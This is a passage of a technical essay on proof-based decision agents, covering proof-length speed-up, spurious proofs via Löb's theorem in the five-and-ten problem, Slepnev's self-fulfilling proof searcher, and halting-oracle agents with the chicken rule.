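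Stronger axioms can shorten proofs by even more. Kurt Gödel announced the first result of this kind, his speed-up theorem, in 1936. It compares each system in a series with the next: PA covers only numbers, second-order arithmetic adds sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds sets of those sets, and so on. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorem of PA has a proof of length k in second-order arithmetic, while its shortest proof in PA is longer than f(k).

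Gödel never published a proof. According to *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021), Gödel measured length in steps, and others later proved the theorem for length in symbols. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof for steps in arithmetic with addition and multiplication. Its result is stronger than a computable speed-up. For some fixed k, a series of PA's theorems all have second-order proofs of at most k steps, but no fixed number of steps is enough to prove all of them in PA. For a proof-based agent, the number of symbols is the relevant measure, because PA has infinitely many axioms and an agent that limited only the number of steps would have infinitely many proofs to check.

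The version for symbols doesn't need anything as strong as second-order arithmetic. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1971), in *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms*, showed that a single new axiom is enough. Let X be any statement that S can't prove, and let S+X be the system S with X as an extra axiom. Pudlak gives the proof, which works much like the halting argument:

1. Suppose some computable f limits the speed-up, so that every theorem of S with a proof of length m in S+X has a proof of length at most f(m) in S.
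2. For any statement Y, the statement "X or Y" has a short proof in S+X, which simply states the axiom X and weakens it.
3. So if S can prove "X or Y" at all, it has a proof within a length we can calculate. We can search that far and find out whether S proves it.
4. S proves "X or Y" exactly when S with the extra axiom "not X" proves Y. The search would therefore decide what follows from S and "not X".
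5. No program can decide this if S contains PA, because S with "not X" is then a consistent system that contains PA. So f doesn't exist.

A world in which the agent's payoff depends on the consistency of PA shows what this can do to L:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 5
    if PA has a proof of "0=1" with at most 10**100 symbols:
        return 0
    return 10
```

PA is consistent, so action 2 yields 10. An intended proof has to show that PA contains no contradiction of up to 10^100 symbols. If S is PA, such a proof exists, but it is very long. Buss reports a result of Harvey Friedman and Pudlak that, for some fixed ε > 0, any proof in PA that PA has no contradiction of up to n symbols must be at least n^ε symbols long. For one version of the logical rules, Pudlak improved this lower bound to a constant times n/(log n)^2. For n = 10^100, that is about 10^95 symbols, ignoring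 the constant.

Now let S be PA with the extra axiom "PA is consistent". This axiom rules out contradictions of every length, so the proof only has to apply it to length 10^100, which takes few symbols beyond those needed to describe the program. The world is the same as before, with short code and an enormous running time, because the second branch tries more than 2^(10^100) texts. But an agent that searches in S can find the intended proof for the 10 with a moderate N, while an agent that searches in PA cannot realistically reach it.

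Two systems can prove the same relevant theorems and still differ this much in proof length. Gödel–Bernays set theory adds classes to the usual set theory, Zermelo–Fraenkel (ZF), but proves nothing about sets that ZF doesn't. Pudlak shows that a sequence of statements about sets has proofs of polynomial length in Gödel–Bernays, while the shortest proofs in ZF grow as a fixed power of a tower of exponentials. So even if we know exactly which outcome implications S proves, we don't know which ones the agent will find.

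If we give the agent the strongest system we trust, some proofs will be shorter, but we still won't have a rule for N, because the halting argument applies to every sound system whose proofs a program can check.

### Tampering with the proof system

In the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a reader suggested using proof lengths to tell silly implications from serious ones. Slepnev objected that he could defeat such a test by "maliciously tweaking the formal system to make some proofs longer than others".

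One such system is S with the added requirement that any proof whose last line mentions action 2 must begin with a million lines that read "0=0". A program can still check proofs in polynomial time, which is the only property Pudlak names that every formalization of proof must have. The altered system also proves exactly the same statements as S, so it is sound if S is. But in the plain five-and-ten world, an agent with N = 10,000 now finds only the proof for action 1 and takes the 5.

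Slepnev concluded that any proof that an agent behaves correctly must rely on "the intimate details of the proof enumeration order", and that nobody knew how to talk about such details formally. The fixed-length agent depends less on this order than the designs that stop early, because it uses the order only to break ties. But it still depends on L, and a claim such as "10,000 symbols are enough for the five-and-ten world" has no definite meaning without specified axioms, rules and notation.

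### Rewriting the world

L can also change when someone rewrites the world as a different program that returns the same value. One contributor to the same discussion pointed out that an agent with a halting oracle can "unscramble" the new program and reason about the original, if S can prove the two programs equivalent.

An agent with a length limit has to fit the unscrambling into its search. Let U'() be the rewritten world, and let e be the length of the shortest proof that U'() and U() return the same value, counting only proofs that work for either action. By joining this proof to an intended proof about U(), the agent gets one about U'():

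L for U'() ≤ L for U() + e + a small amount for the joining steps

If the rewriting only renames some variables, e is small. But e can also be larger than any computable function of the code length, as the world that begins with task() shows. That world returns the same value as the plain five-and-ten world whenever task() finishes, and proving the two equivalent requires proving that task() finishes.

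Slepnev accepted this dependence when he returned to the problem in 2012. He noted that his proof that a later design was correct relied on the exact form of each world program, and might fail for a logically equivalent one. For programs without inputs, he argued, "logically equivalent" means only that they return the same value, and an agent shouldn't treat all such worlds alike. Suppose the agent takes the 10 in the five-and-ten world. That world then returns 10, and so does this one:

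```
def U():
    return 10
```

The two programs are logically equivalent, but the agent's action determines the payoff in the first and makes no difference in the second. A theory that gave the same answer for all equivalent programs couldn't distinguish these worlds.

This is a good reason not to expect a correctness proof to survive every equivalent rewriting, but it doesn't justify a failure when the rewriting leaves the effect of each action unchanged. For example, adding a pointless call to task() before the five-and-ten choice doesn't change the fact that action 1 yields 5 and action 2 yields 10. But if proving that task() finishes takes more than N symbols, the agent may find no outcome implication for either action. In that case it returns its default, action 1, and gets 5, though it would have taken the 10 without the call to task().

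## What goes wrong when the agent acts on the first proofs it finds?

The first-proof agent has no limit on proof length. It goes through all texts in a fixed order, keeps the first payoff it proves for each action, and stops as soon as it has a payoff for every action:

```
def A():
    found = {}
    for each text p, in a fixed order:
        if p is a proof in S of "A()=a implies U()=u" and a is not in found:
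            found[a] = u
        if found has a payoff for every action:
            return the action with the highest payoff in found
```

Nobody has to choose an N for this agent, and it always stops in a world where every action has an intended proof, but it may stop too early.

### A payoff of 0 for the better action

Suppose that in the five-and-ten world, where action 1 yields 5 and action 2 yields 10, the search comes across proofs of these two implications first:

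1. A()=1 ⇒ U()=5
2. A()=2 ⇒ U()=0

The agent now has a payoff for each action. It compares 5 with 0, returns 1 and gets 5. That makes the second implication true, because its premise, that the agent returns 2, is false. If the agent had returned 2, the implication would have been false, and a sound S couldn't have proved it. So S can prove the implication only because the agent doesn't take action 2, and the agent doesn't take action 2 because it found this proof.

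The pseudonymous contributor orthonormal gives the same example in *Decision Theories* (2012), with payoffs of $1 and $10, and remarks that "a bad self-fulfilling prophecy is just as consistent as a good one".

The fixed-length agent avoids this if its N covers the intended proofs. Even if it found a proof of A()=2 ⇒ U()=0, it would keep searching, find a proof of A()=2 ⇒ U()=10 as well, and choose action 2 to get 10. That would make A()=2 ⇒ U()=0 false, so a sound S cannot prove it about this agent. The first-proof agent stops before it reaches the proof of A()=2 ⇒ U()=10.

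If S is sound, the first-proof agent, like the fixed-length agent, always gets the payoff it proved for the action it takes. It can be wrong only about the other action, and any wrong payoff it proves for that action is no higher than the one it gets.

Fallenstein's December 2013 workshop note, *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, traces the problem to the comparison between actions. An agent that only wants a payoff of at least 7 can look for one proof of the form "A()=a implies U() is at least 7" and take that action without comparing it to others. Taking the action makes the premise true, so the conclusion must be true as well. An agent that wants the highest payoff also has to rely on an implication about an action it then doesn't take, so its behavior never tests that implication.

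This shows only that no contradiction would follow if S had a proof of A()=2 ⇒ U()=0 and the agent found it early. It doesn't show that S has such a proof, or that the agent would find it early.

### Where the proof comes from

For some agents, Löb's theorem supplies the proof. *Embedded Agency* describes one that spends a set amount of time looking for a single proof that action 1 yields x and action 2 yields y, where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. It takes action 1 if it finds such a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise takes action 2. It seems, then, that this agent should always get the 10.

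Let P be the statement "A()=1 ⇒ U()=5, and A()=2 ⇒ U()=0".

1. Suppose S proves P, and the proof is short enough for the agent to find. Then the agent finds a proof with x greater than y, and returns 1.
2. The world returns 5, so the first half of P is true. The agent doesn't return 2, so the second half is true too.
3. S can follow lines 1 and 2 by reading the code. So S proves that if P is provable, P is true.
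4. By Löb's theorem, S proves P. If the search is long enough, the agent finds a proof with x greater than y, and takes the 5.

The agent will also find the intended proof, in which x is 5 and y is 10, but its rule gives it no reason to act on that one. Fallenstein calls such an agent a "meliorizer", which has a fallback action and abandons it only for one it can prove is better. Fallenstein considered this design because a realistic agent usually can't prove that any action is the best, and might settle for a proven improvement. The problem remains because the agent still needs a payoff for the fallback it is about to reject.

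*Embedded Agency* concedes that this example cheats slightly, because action 1 is the one the agent takes when it finds a proof and action 2 is the default. The first-proof agent treats both actions alike. One can try the same argument on it, and Benson-Tilsen sets out how far it goes:

1. S proves A()=1 ⇒ U()=5 from the code of the world, and the agent finds this proof.
2. Suppose S proves A()=1. Then S also proves A()=2 ⇒ U()=0, and the agent finds this proof.
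3. The agent compares 5 with 0 and returns 1.
4. So if S proves A()=1, then A()=1. By Löb's theorem, S proves A()=1, and the agent takes the 5.

The argument is weak where lines 1 and 2 say "the agent finds this proof", because a proof may exist without being the first one the agent finds for that action. S can't always prove these steps. If it could, the same argument with the two actions swapped would show that the agent returns 2, and S would contradict itself. To justify line 2, S has to prove that any proof of A()=2 ⇒ U()=0 comes before every proof of a different payoff for action 2 in the search order. Benson-Tilsen concludes that this kind of self-knowledge is dangerous for the agent.

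### A searcher that accepts only one answer

Fallenstein first pointed out that spurious proofs are a problem for agents like these, and Nesov and orthonormal asked for a concrete example. In the discussion under *Decision Theories*, orthonormal guessed that a hostile programmer could plant a misleading proof where the agent would read it. They were discussing an imagined tournament in which programs can read each other's code, so anyone who knew an agent's code in advance could try to exploit it.

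Nesov didn't see how this could work. If the agent begins by checking any proof that someone gives it, a proof about the agent's action must cover what the agent does while reading that proof. The more the agent reads, the longer the proof has to be, so no proof seemed short enough for the agent to read in full. He allowed, though, that "some quining trick might work".

Slepnev found the trick and published it on 25 March 2012 in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. His agent takes a proof as its input. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it decides on its own. To show that action a is best, the proof must establish a best-action statement, meaning that for some number u, taking a yields u and not taking a yields at most u.

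A fixed proof P can't contain a statement about what the agent does when given P, because P would have to be longer than itself. Slepnev therefore replaced P with a short program, Q(), that produces the proof. The statement can now mention Q() without containing the proof:

```
def Q():
    for each text p, in a fixed order:
        if p is a proof in S of X:
            return p

def A(P):
    if P proves in S a best-action statement for some action a:
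        return a
    decide by other means

def U():
    if A(Q()) == 1:
        return 5
    return 10
```

X is the best-action statement for the worse action: "A(Q())=1 ⇒ U()=5, and A(Q())≠1 ⇒ U()≤5". The definitions of Q and X refer to each other, which quining allows. If S had no proof of X, Q would run forever. But S has one:

1. Suppose S proves X. Since Q goes through all proofs, it finds a proof of X and returns it.
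2. The agent checks this proof, sees that it is valid, and returns 1.
3. The world returns 5, which makes the first half of X true. The second half is true because its premise, that the agent doesn't return 1, is false.
4. S can establish lines 1 to 3 from the code, so it proves that if X is provable, X is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, S proves X. Q therefore finds a proof, the agent returns 1, and the payoff is 5.

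S's proof is valid and the statement it proves is true. The agent gets exactly the 5 that the statement mentions. The second half of X does not contradict the last line of the world's code, which would give the agent 10, because that line never runs.

The argument doesn't depend on 5 being close to 10. If action 1 yielded −1,000,000, we could replace 5 with −1,000,000 throughout X, and all five lines would still hold. The agent would then act on a valid proof that no other action yields more than −1,000,000. Slepnev concluded that an agent can't rely on a proof searcher just because it returns only valid proofs, since valid arguments "can make the agent choose arbitrary actions".

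Nesov argued in the comments that the danger comes from combining Q, which passes over natural arguments and accepts only a spurious one, with an agent that acts on whatever Q returns. In the five-and-ten world, S has an easy proof that action 2 is best, which reads the two payoffs off the code. An ordinary search would accept this proof, but Q discards it and keeps looking, which Nesov called "motivated skepticism". Q still finds a proof it accepts, because rejecting all others makes line 1 of the argument work. If Q could also return the proof for action 2, then "S proves X" would no longer imply that the agent receives a proof of X.

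As written, Q is hopelessly slow because it tries every text in turn. Slepnev asked whether a program could construct the self-referential proof directly, perhaps by following the steps in the proof of Löb's theorem. He had first tried to build Q that way and failed. A commenter, gRR, sketched a program that would join two ready-made proofs: one that X is true if Q() outputs a valid proof of X, and one that Q()'s output is such a proof. Nobody in the discussion worked out the details.

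### A delay in front of the better payoff

An agent's designer has no reason to build Q on purpose, but Slepnev worried that someone might build one by accident. His example was the padded world, in which a long and complicated computation, slow(), runs before the world pays out the 10.

The intended proof that action 2 is best has to show that slow() finishes, but the spurious proof that action 1 is best does not need this step. In the spurious proof, the fact that action 1 yields 5 follows directly from the code, and the claim about action 2 rests only on the Löb argument, which depends on what the agent does with the proof. The code of slow() adds some symbols to the spurious proof, but the running time of slow() doesn't affect the proof's length. If the spurious proof has 50,000 symbols and the shortest proof that slow() finishes has 5,000,000, as in the earlier example, the spurious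 proof is a hundredth as long as the intended one.

To save time, a designer might have the searcher begin with the actions that are likely to have short proofs. In the padded world, the searcher would then look for proofs that action 1 is best and leave action 2 for later. Slepnev called this an "innocuous design decision". During its first phase, however, such a searcher behaves like Q, because it passes over anything that favours action 2. If that phase is long enough for the Löb argument, the searcher returns the spurious proof and the agent takes the 5.

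Slepnev added what he called a "plot twist". Change the last line of the padded world so that it pays 0 after the delay:

```
def U():
    if A(Q()) == 1:
        return 5
    slow()
    return 0
```

Action 1 is now the right choice, and the agent takes it, but only because of the same spurious argument as before, which doesn't depend on what comes after slow(). It would have taken action 1 just as readily if the payoff in the last line had been 10, or a million. So a correct choice doesn't show that the agent had a good reason for it. To find out, we would have to look at the proof, or change the payoff that the proof doesn't use and see whether the agent's action changes.

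### Can a world fool an agent that searches in order of length?

Slepnev's agent fails because it trusts a searcher to pick its proofs. After Slepnev published the example, orthonormal asked whether the same failure could occur without the searcher. The first question was about an agent that goes through all proofs, shortest first, and acts on the first statement it proves about which action is best. Orthonormal asked whether someone could write a world in which a particular spurious proof is certain to come first. The second question was whether, if the agent had a halting oracle, a world using the same oracle could hide the genuine statement from the agent and leave only a spurious one. Slepnev answered that both questions were reasonable and that he didn't know the answers.

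The padded world looks like a candidate for the first question. Let X be the best-action statement for action 1 again, with A() in place of A(Q()), and suppose X has a proof of m symbols. To conclude that the agent takes action 1, we have to rule out a proof of the best-action statement for action 2 with fewer than m symbols. The intended proof is far longer than that. But S would have to prove that there is no other, shorter one, and the proof would have to be brief, or the Löb argument itself would grow longer than m. Nobody has explained how S could do that.

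The commenter gRR tried several worlds. The first ran its own search for a proof of X, up to a very large length N, and gave a payoff of 5 for action 1 if it found one. Slepnev objected that the code doesn't imply "if X is provable, then X is true", because the agent might find a different proof earlier and act on that.

So gRR had the world falsify every other best-action statement. If the world found a proof that some action a is best with a payoff of u, the payoff would be u − 1 for taking a and u + 1 for anything else. If the agent's system S is sound, it then has no such proof that the world could find. But S would have to prove this about itself, and Slepnev pointed out that it can't assume its own soundness. gRR next argued that if S is unsound in this way, it contradicts itself and proves everything, including X. Slepnev replied that this shows only that X is *provable*, when the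 argument needs X to be *true*.

A third world first searched for a proof of X alone, and if it found one, it gave a payoff of 5 for action 1 and 0 for every other action. Here X does follow from its own provability, so S proves X by Löb's theorem. This time gRR noticed the flaw without help. The proof of X doesn't depend on the agent, so this world gives every agent 5 for action 1 and 0 for anything else. An agent that takes action 1 has therefore chosen correctly, whereas an agent is fooled only if it misses a better payoff.

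### The eleven-step attempt

gRR's last attempt met that requirement. The agent searches in PA, in order of length, and acts on the first best-action statement it proves. The world searches in a stronger system, PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent:

```
def U():
    if PA + "PA is consistent" has a proof of "A()=1" with fewer than N symbols:
        return 5 if A() == 1 else 0
    return 10 if A() == 2 else 0
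```

If the agent returned 2, the payoff would be 10, because the stronger system is sound and so could not prove that the agent returns 1. Returning 1 would therefore be a mistake, but gRR claimed that the agent does return 1.

The argument uses three statements:

- W: the world's search finds a proof of A()=1.
- F: for some u, A()=1 ⇒ U()=u, and A()≠1 ⇒ U()<u. This says that action 1 is strictly best.
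- G: for some action a other than 1 and some u, A()=a ⇒ U()=u, and A()≠a ⇒ U()≤u. This says that some other action is best.

Each of the following lines is supposed to be a theorem of the stronger system:

1. If W, then F. By the code of the world, action 1 then yields 5 and everything else yields 0.
2. If F, then not G, by the definitions of F and G.
3. If W, then not G, from lines 1 and 2.
4. If not G, then PA doesn't prove G, because PA is consistent.
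5. PA proves "if W, then F", since PA can also read the code of the world.
6. If PA proves W, then PA proves F, from line 5.
7. If W, then PA proves W, since PA can check the proof that the world has found.
8. If W, then PA proves F and doesn't prove G, from lines 3, 4, 6 and 7.
9. If PA proves F and doesn't prove G, then A()=1, by the code of the agent.
10. If W, then A()=1, from lines 8 and 9.
11. A()=1, by Löb's theorem.

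The extra axiom is there for line 4. gRR's earlier attempts had needed a system to vouch for itself, whereas here a stronger system vouches for a weaker one. (Line 4 still claims too much, because a consistent system can prove false statements.)

Slepnev asked whether line 2 relied on special features of the two programs, because in general it fails. Suppose A() returns 2 and U() returns 0. Then F is true with u = 1, because its first half has a false premise and the payoff of 0 is less than 1. G is also true, with a = 2 and u = 0, so F doesn't exclude G.

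The special features of gRR's world don't help. If the world's search had found a proof of A()=1 but the agent returned 2, the payoff would be exactly 0, which is Slepnev's counterexample. Excluding this case requires knowing that the agent returns 1 when the world has a proof that it does, but that is line 10, which the argument is supposed to establish.

Line 2 also fails in the case gRR was aiming for, where A() returns 1 and U() returns 5. Take a = 2 and u = 5 in G. The first half, A()=2 ⇒ U()=5, is true because U() returns 5, and the second half is true because 5 is at most 5. G is true whenever U() returns a number, since we can always let u be that number. PA can also prove G by writing out the run of the world program. So if the programs finish, PA proves G, contrary to line 8.

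This means fixing line 2 won't make the argument work. For every action, PA proves some best-action statement, and the agent's choice depends on which of these proofs is shortest. gRR's eleven lines cover only whether proofs exist, not which is shortest. The agent may still return 1 in this world, but the argument doesn't establish that. In the discussion, gRR didn't reply to Slepnev's objection.

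### What was proved, and what came later

Slepnev proved that an agent that acts on any valid proof it receives can get the worse payoff if the proof comes from a searcher like Q. The result about the agent in *Embedded Agency*, which leaves its default only for a proven improvement, is just as well established. It is a conjecture that a world can also make an agent that searches strictly by proof length get the worse payoff.

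Later accounts make this problem sound more settled than it is. *Decision Theories* credits gRR with a proof that "a game with malicious code" can fool an agent with a good proof searcher. *Embedded Agency* says that an agent that tries short proofs first takes the 10 in the plain five-and-ten world, but that in a provably equivalent world that is harder to predict, the shortest proof will bypass the complicated part and be spurious. Slepnev's remark about padding said only that this may happen, and *Embedded Agency*, an informal survey, gives no derivation of the stronger claim.

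Benson-Tilsen's paper of 2014 comes closest to an answer. It proves its results for what MIRI's *New report* (2014), the announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes as a special case, in which the search order is simple and the agent knows it. The agent asks a halting oracle about one possible payoff after another and keeps the first that S can prove for each action. If two actions tie, it takes the one with the higher number. In the five-and-ten world, suppose it starts with a payoff of 5 for action 1 and a payoff of 0 for action 2:

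1. Suppose S proves that the agent doesn't take action 2. Then S proves every payoff for action 2, and the agent keeps the first one it asks about, which is 0.
2. For action 1 the agent first asks about 5. S proves this from the code, so the agent keeps 5.
3. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes action 1, and so doesn't take action 2.
4. S can establish lines 1 to 3, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent doesn't take action 2. The agent takes the 5.

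If the agent started with 10 for action 2, line 1 would give it 10, line 3 would fail, and it would take the 10. It also takes the 10 if it starts with 0 for both actions. S then proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, because if this is provable, the agent keeps 0 for action 1 and either 0 or 10 for action 2, and it chooses action 2 even in a tie. The agent makes the right choice despite a spurious payoff of 0 for action 1, much as in Slepnev's plot twist. The three cases differ only in the order of the questions.

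This shows that an agent can lose the better payoff through search order alone, even in the simplest world and without a malicious searcher. It doesn't answer orthonormal's first question, because these agents order their search by payoff, not by proof length. An agent with an oracle will find any payoff that S can prove when it asks about it, so S can work out what the agent keeps from the order of the questions. If the agent searched by length, S would first have to prove which of two proofs is shorter. The second question also stays open, because Benson-Tilsen assumes that S can prove the real payoff of the action the agent takes, and orthonormal asked about worlds built to prevent such proofs.

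## What changes if the agent has a halting oracle?

The fixed-length agent can miss a proof longer than N, and the first-proof agent can stop before it reaches the proof it needs. In December 2011, Slepnev and Nesov avoided both failures by giving the agent a halting oracle. No real program can do what the oracle does, so *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* describes what an ideal agent would choose but not how to build one.

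The agent uses the oracle to find out what S proves. For any statement X, a program can go through all texts in order and halt when it reaches a proof of X in S. This program halts exactly when S proves X, so the agent asks the oracle whether it halts. The oracle answers at once, even if the shortest proof has 10^100 symbols.

```
def A():
    for each action a:
        if S proves "A() does not return a":
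            return a
    for each action a:
        find a number u such that S proves "A()=a implies U()=u"
        if there is none:
            give up
    return the action with the highest u
```

The first loop applies the chicken rule, under which the agent takes any action that S proves it won't take. Nesov said he worked out the rule around April 2011, in the form "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". He and others had been discussing agents without oracles on a mailing list, and they needed various extra conditions to show that such agents would find the intended proofs. When Slepnev posted a thought experiment with an oracle, Nesov pointed out that the chicken rule gave a much neater result in that setting.

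A halting oracle tells whether an ordinary program halts, and a reader objected that A() and U() aren't ordinary programs because they consult the oracle. Slepnev replied that the agent asks the oracle only about proof searches, which don't consult it. S still needs some axioms about the oracle, because the proofs are about A() and U(), which do. For Newcomb's problem, he thought S only needed to know that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question.

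### The two lemmas

Slepnev used two lemmas to show that in Newcomb's problem the agent takes only the second box, which is action 1.

**Lemma 1.** S proves A()=1 ⇒ U()=1,000,000 and A()=2 ⇒ U()=1,000.

Both follow from the text of U(), without looking at how A() works.

**Lemma 2.** If S is sound, it proves no other payoff for either action.

1. Suppose S proves some other payoff for action 1, such as A()=1 ⇒ U()=42.
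2. By Lemma 1, S also proves A()=1 ⇒ U()=1,000,000. U() can't return both numbers, so S proves that A() does not return 1.
3. The chicken rule now applies, and the agent returns 1. (If S has ruled out action 2 as well and the agent checks that one first, it returns 2.)
4. In either case the agent has taken an action that S proved it doesn't take. S has proved something false, so it isn't sound. The same argument works for action 2.

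So if S is sound, the chicken rule never applies. The agent finds 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2, and returns 1. In the five-and-ten world, it takes the 10 for the same reasons.

Proof length no longer matters, because the agent can use the oracle to determine whether a proof exists, however long it is. In the padded world, the agent takes the 10, just as it does in the plain version. Adding a million lines of "0=0" to the start of every proof about action 2 wouldn't change its choice either.

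With a halting oracle and the chicken rule, each action has only one provable payoff, so the agent finds the same payoffs whatever order it searches in. Benson-Tilsen's agent had an oracle but no chicken rule, and it took the 5 if it first asked whether taking the 10 provably yields 0. That result depended on S proving "if S proves that the agent doesn't take action 2, then the agent doesn't take action 2". With the chicken rule, S can no longer prove this, because a proof that the agent won't take action 2 would make the agent take it, unless S also proved that the agent won't take action 1.

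### Why S has to be sound

Slepnev first wrote that a wrong payoff would make S inconsistent. A reader, Misha, pointed out that it would only make S unsound, and Slepnev corrected the post. To be inconsistent, S would also have to prove that the agent *does* take the action.

Consistency was enough for the fixed-length agent because that agent's whole run can be written out as a proof in S, so S proves what it returns. The oracle agent's run contains the oracle's answers. S can prove that the answer "yes, S proves X" is correct, because the proof of X can be checked step by step. But S can't prove that "no, S doesn't prove X" is correct for any X. An inconsistent S would prove everything, so a proof that S fails to prove something would also prove that S is consistent, which S can't do if it is consistent. An agent that gets past the chicken rule has received a "no" for every action, so S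 can't prove what it does next, even though the agent is still deterministic.

Contributors to the discussion worked out how much consistency the argument requires. Suppose the agent checks action 1 first:

1. If S proves that the agent doesn't return 1, the agent returns 1. S can prove this from the code.
2. S can verify its own proofs. So if S proves that the agent doesn't return 1, it also proves that it has done so, and by line 1 it proves that the agent returns 1.
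3. S is then inconsistent. So a consistent S doesn't rule out action 1.

The argument for action 2 needs a stronger assumption. The agent returns 2 under the chicken rule only if S has not ruled out action 1, and S can't prove that it hasn't. But S with the extra axiom "S is consistent" can, by lines 1 to 3. So if S rules out action 2, this stronger system proves both that the agent returns 2 and that it doesn't. The chicken rule therefore never applies if the stronger system is consistent. The soundness of S is more than enough to ensure this.

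The system PA plus "PA is inconsistent" shows what can happen when the proof system is consistent but unsound. Let S be this system, and suppose it has full axioms about how the oracle works. S proves that it is inconsistent, and so that it proves everything, including that the agent doesn't return 1. Using the agent's code, S then proves that the agent returns 1 and doesn't return 2. When the agent consults the oracle, it finds no proof in S that it doesn't return 1, because S is actually consistent. It does find that S proves it doesn't return 2, so it returns 2 and gets 1,000. The agent acts without considering payoffs, and its choice depends on the order of its checks. If it had checked action 2 first, the same reasoning would have led it to return 1.

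S can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove Lemma 2 either, as Slepnev confirmed to a reader. Proving that the agent takes one box therefore requires a stronger system, such as the usual set theory if S is PA. The agent itself consults only S. If it consulted the stronger system, it would be misled in the way another reader described, because a system able to prove "the agent returns 1" would also prove every payoff for action 2.

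### Best according to S

The model defines the best action without relying on a length limit, a search order or an idea of which proofs are intended. Suppose S is sound and proves a payoff for every action. Then it proves only one payoff for each action, by the argument for Lemma 2. The agent takes the action with the highest proved payoff and, like the fixed-length agent, actually gets that payoff. Slepnev described this as optimality relative to S, since the agent takes whichever action S proves to be best, if there is one.

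Nesov pointed out that because S doesn't rule out any action, we can add "A()=2" to its axioms without a contradiction, even if the agent in fact returns 1. This gives a consistent theory of what follows from action 2, which is the kind of thing we want from a counterfactual. He then decided that this was less interesting than he had hoped, because one could get much the same theories by replacing the agent with an equivalent program that S can't understand. That requires knowing every place where the agent occurs in the world, though, and finding those places was the problem that proof search was supposed to solve. A consistent theory can also be wrong about an action, and in some worlds the chicken rule itself causes this error.

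If some action has no provable payoff, the definition gives no answer. This happens when the payoff depends on a statement that S can't settle even after assuming that the agent takes the action. Slepnev said that such worlds are easy to write, and his agent gives up in them. A reader suggested counting an unprovable payoff as 0 and carrying on. Slepnev agreed that this would work, but he didn't want to call the result optimal, because the action counted as 0 might be worth a million.

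He was thinking mainly of games with other players. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If both players run the same program and have the same payoffs, S proves that their actions are equal. It then proves that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, so the agent cooperates.

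When the two programs differ, S has to connect their actions in some other way. A reader proposed an opponent that cooperates only if it can prove that both players will make the same move. Slepnev argued in eight steps that his agent would give up and the opponent would defect. In one step, he went from "S can't prove that the agent won't fall under the chicken rule" to "S can't prove that the two actions are equal". The reader pointed out that the same inference would also show that S can't prove the agent's action equal to itself, and Slepnev withdrew the argument. He considered games between different programs moderately difficult, and wrote that "we have no foothold at all" for games with different payoffs.

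### Objections to the chicken rule

The rule protects the agent by making it unpredictable to S, but Benson-Tilsen found this unsatisfactory because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule.

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures a number just before choosing it, and only then, so a brain scan can show in advance that it will take the 5. Suppose we add the result of the scan to S as an axiom. S then proves that the agent won't take the 10, so the rule makes the agent take it, and the axiom is false. The lemmas still hold, but only because they assume that S is sound, which it no longer is. If an agent follows this rule, a sound S can't contain a correct prediction of its choice.

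Readers of Slepnev's post suggested replacements. One was to drop the rule and have the agent choose the best action among those that S doesn't rule out. Nesov objected that if S proves that the agent takes some action, the agent will take it without comparing consequences. He called this "a kind of fatalist decision-making", in which the agent asks what it will do according to the laws of nature instead of what it should do.

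Another suggestion was to assume in the proof that every copy of the agent has a small chance of acting at random, so that no action has probability zero. Slepnev answered that this works only if all the copies make the same random choice. In Newcomb's problem, if an agent that normally takes one box randomly takes both while the copy inside the predictor behaves normally, it finds the second box full and gets 1,001,000. Taking both boxes then looks better, which is the mistake the model was meant to avoid.

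### Searching from the highest payoff down

The payoff-ordered agent, which Soares and Fallenstein also discuss, can do without an explicit chicken rule. The forum calls it modal UDT. Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, defined it as an agent that collects every provable implication from an action to an outcome and takes the action with the best outcome. (Readers were already discussing the post in November 2014.) This is the fixed-length agent with the length limit removed. If there are finitely many possible payoffs, we can write it as a search:

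```
def A():
    for each possible payoff u, from highest to lowest:
        for each action a, in a fixed order:
            if S proves "A()=a implies U()=u":
                return a
    return 1
```

The agent asks the oracle about every action at the highest payoff before it moves on to the next highest. The oracle answers each question, so a proof's length doesn't affect when the agent finds it.

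Suppose S proves that the agent doesn't take some action a. Then S also proves that taking a yields the highest possible payoff, because a false premise implies everything. The agent therefore stops during its first round of questions and returns an action that S proves to yield that payoff. If S is sound, the agent gets that payoff. So S can rule out an action only if the agent gets the highest possible payoff. Otherwise S rules out no action, and no action has more than one provable payoff.

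In the discussion under the post by cousin_it, Fallenstein gave a case in which a spurious implication does appear. Take the five-and-ten world, with 5 and 10 as the only possible payoffs, and let the agent ask about action 2 first:

1. The agent's first question is whether S proves A()=2 ⇒ U()=10. S does, from the code of the world, so the agent returns 2.
2. S can verify this "yes", so S proves A()=2, and hence that the agent doesn't return 1.
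3. S therefore also proves A()=1 ⇒ U()=10, which is spurious.

The agent gets the 10 anyway. Slepnev had written that spurious implications would be unprovable, and he accepted the correction. Orthonormal said that an agent has to eliminate "only the malignant ones". The example also shows that this agent can sometimes predict its own choice, which an agent with the chicken rule and a sound S can never do.

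If the agent asks about action 1 first, it would be misled only if S proved A()=1 ⇒ U()=10. The agent would then return 1 and get 5, so S would have proved something false. The oracle's answer is therefore "no", and the agent goes on to action 2.

In this discussion, Slepnev could not remember why the earlier model had needed the chicken rule. Fallenstein explained that the earlier agent looks for only one payoff for each action, so a spurious payoff can keep it from finding the real one. Abram Demski observed that the new design contains "a sort of chicken rule", because the agent will want to take any action it can prove it won't take. Benson-Tilsen likewise compares asking about the highest payoff first to the chicken rule.

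Demski thought the explicit rule was still useful for agents that work with probabilities, because they can't calculate an expected payoff for an action of probability zero. In the obvious version of the rule, the agent immediately takes any action it assigns probability zero. But in the framework Benson-Tilsen considers, this may only raise the action's probability from zero to an infinitesimal amount.

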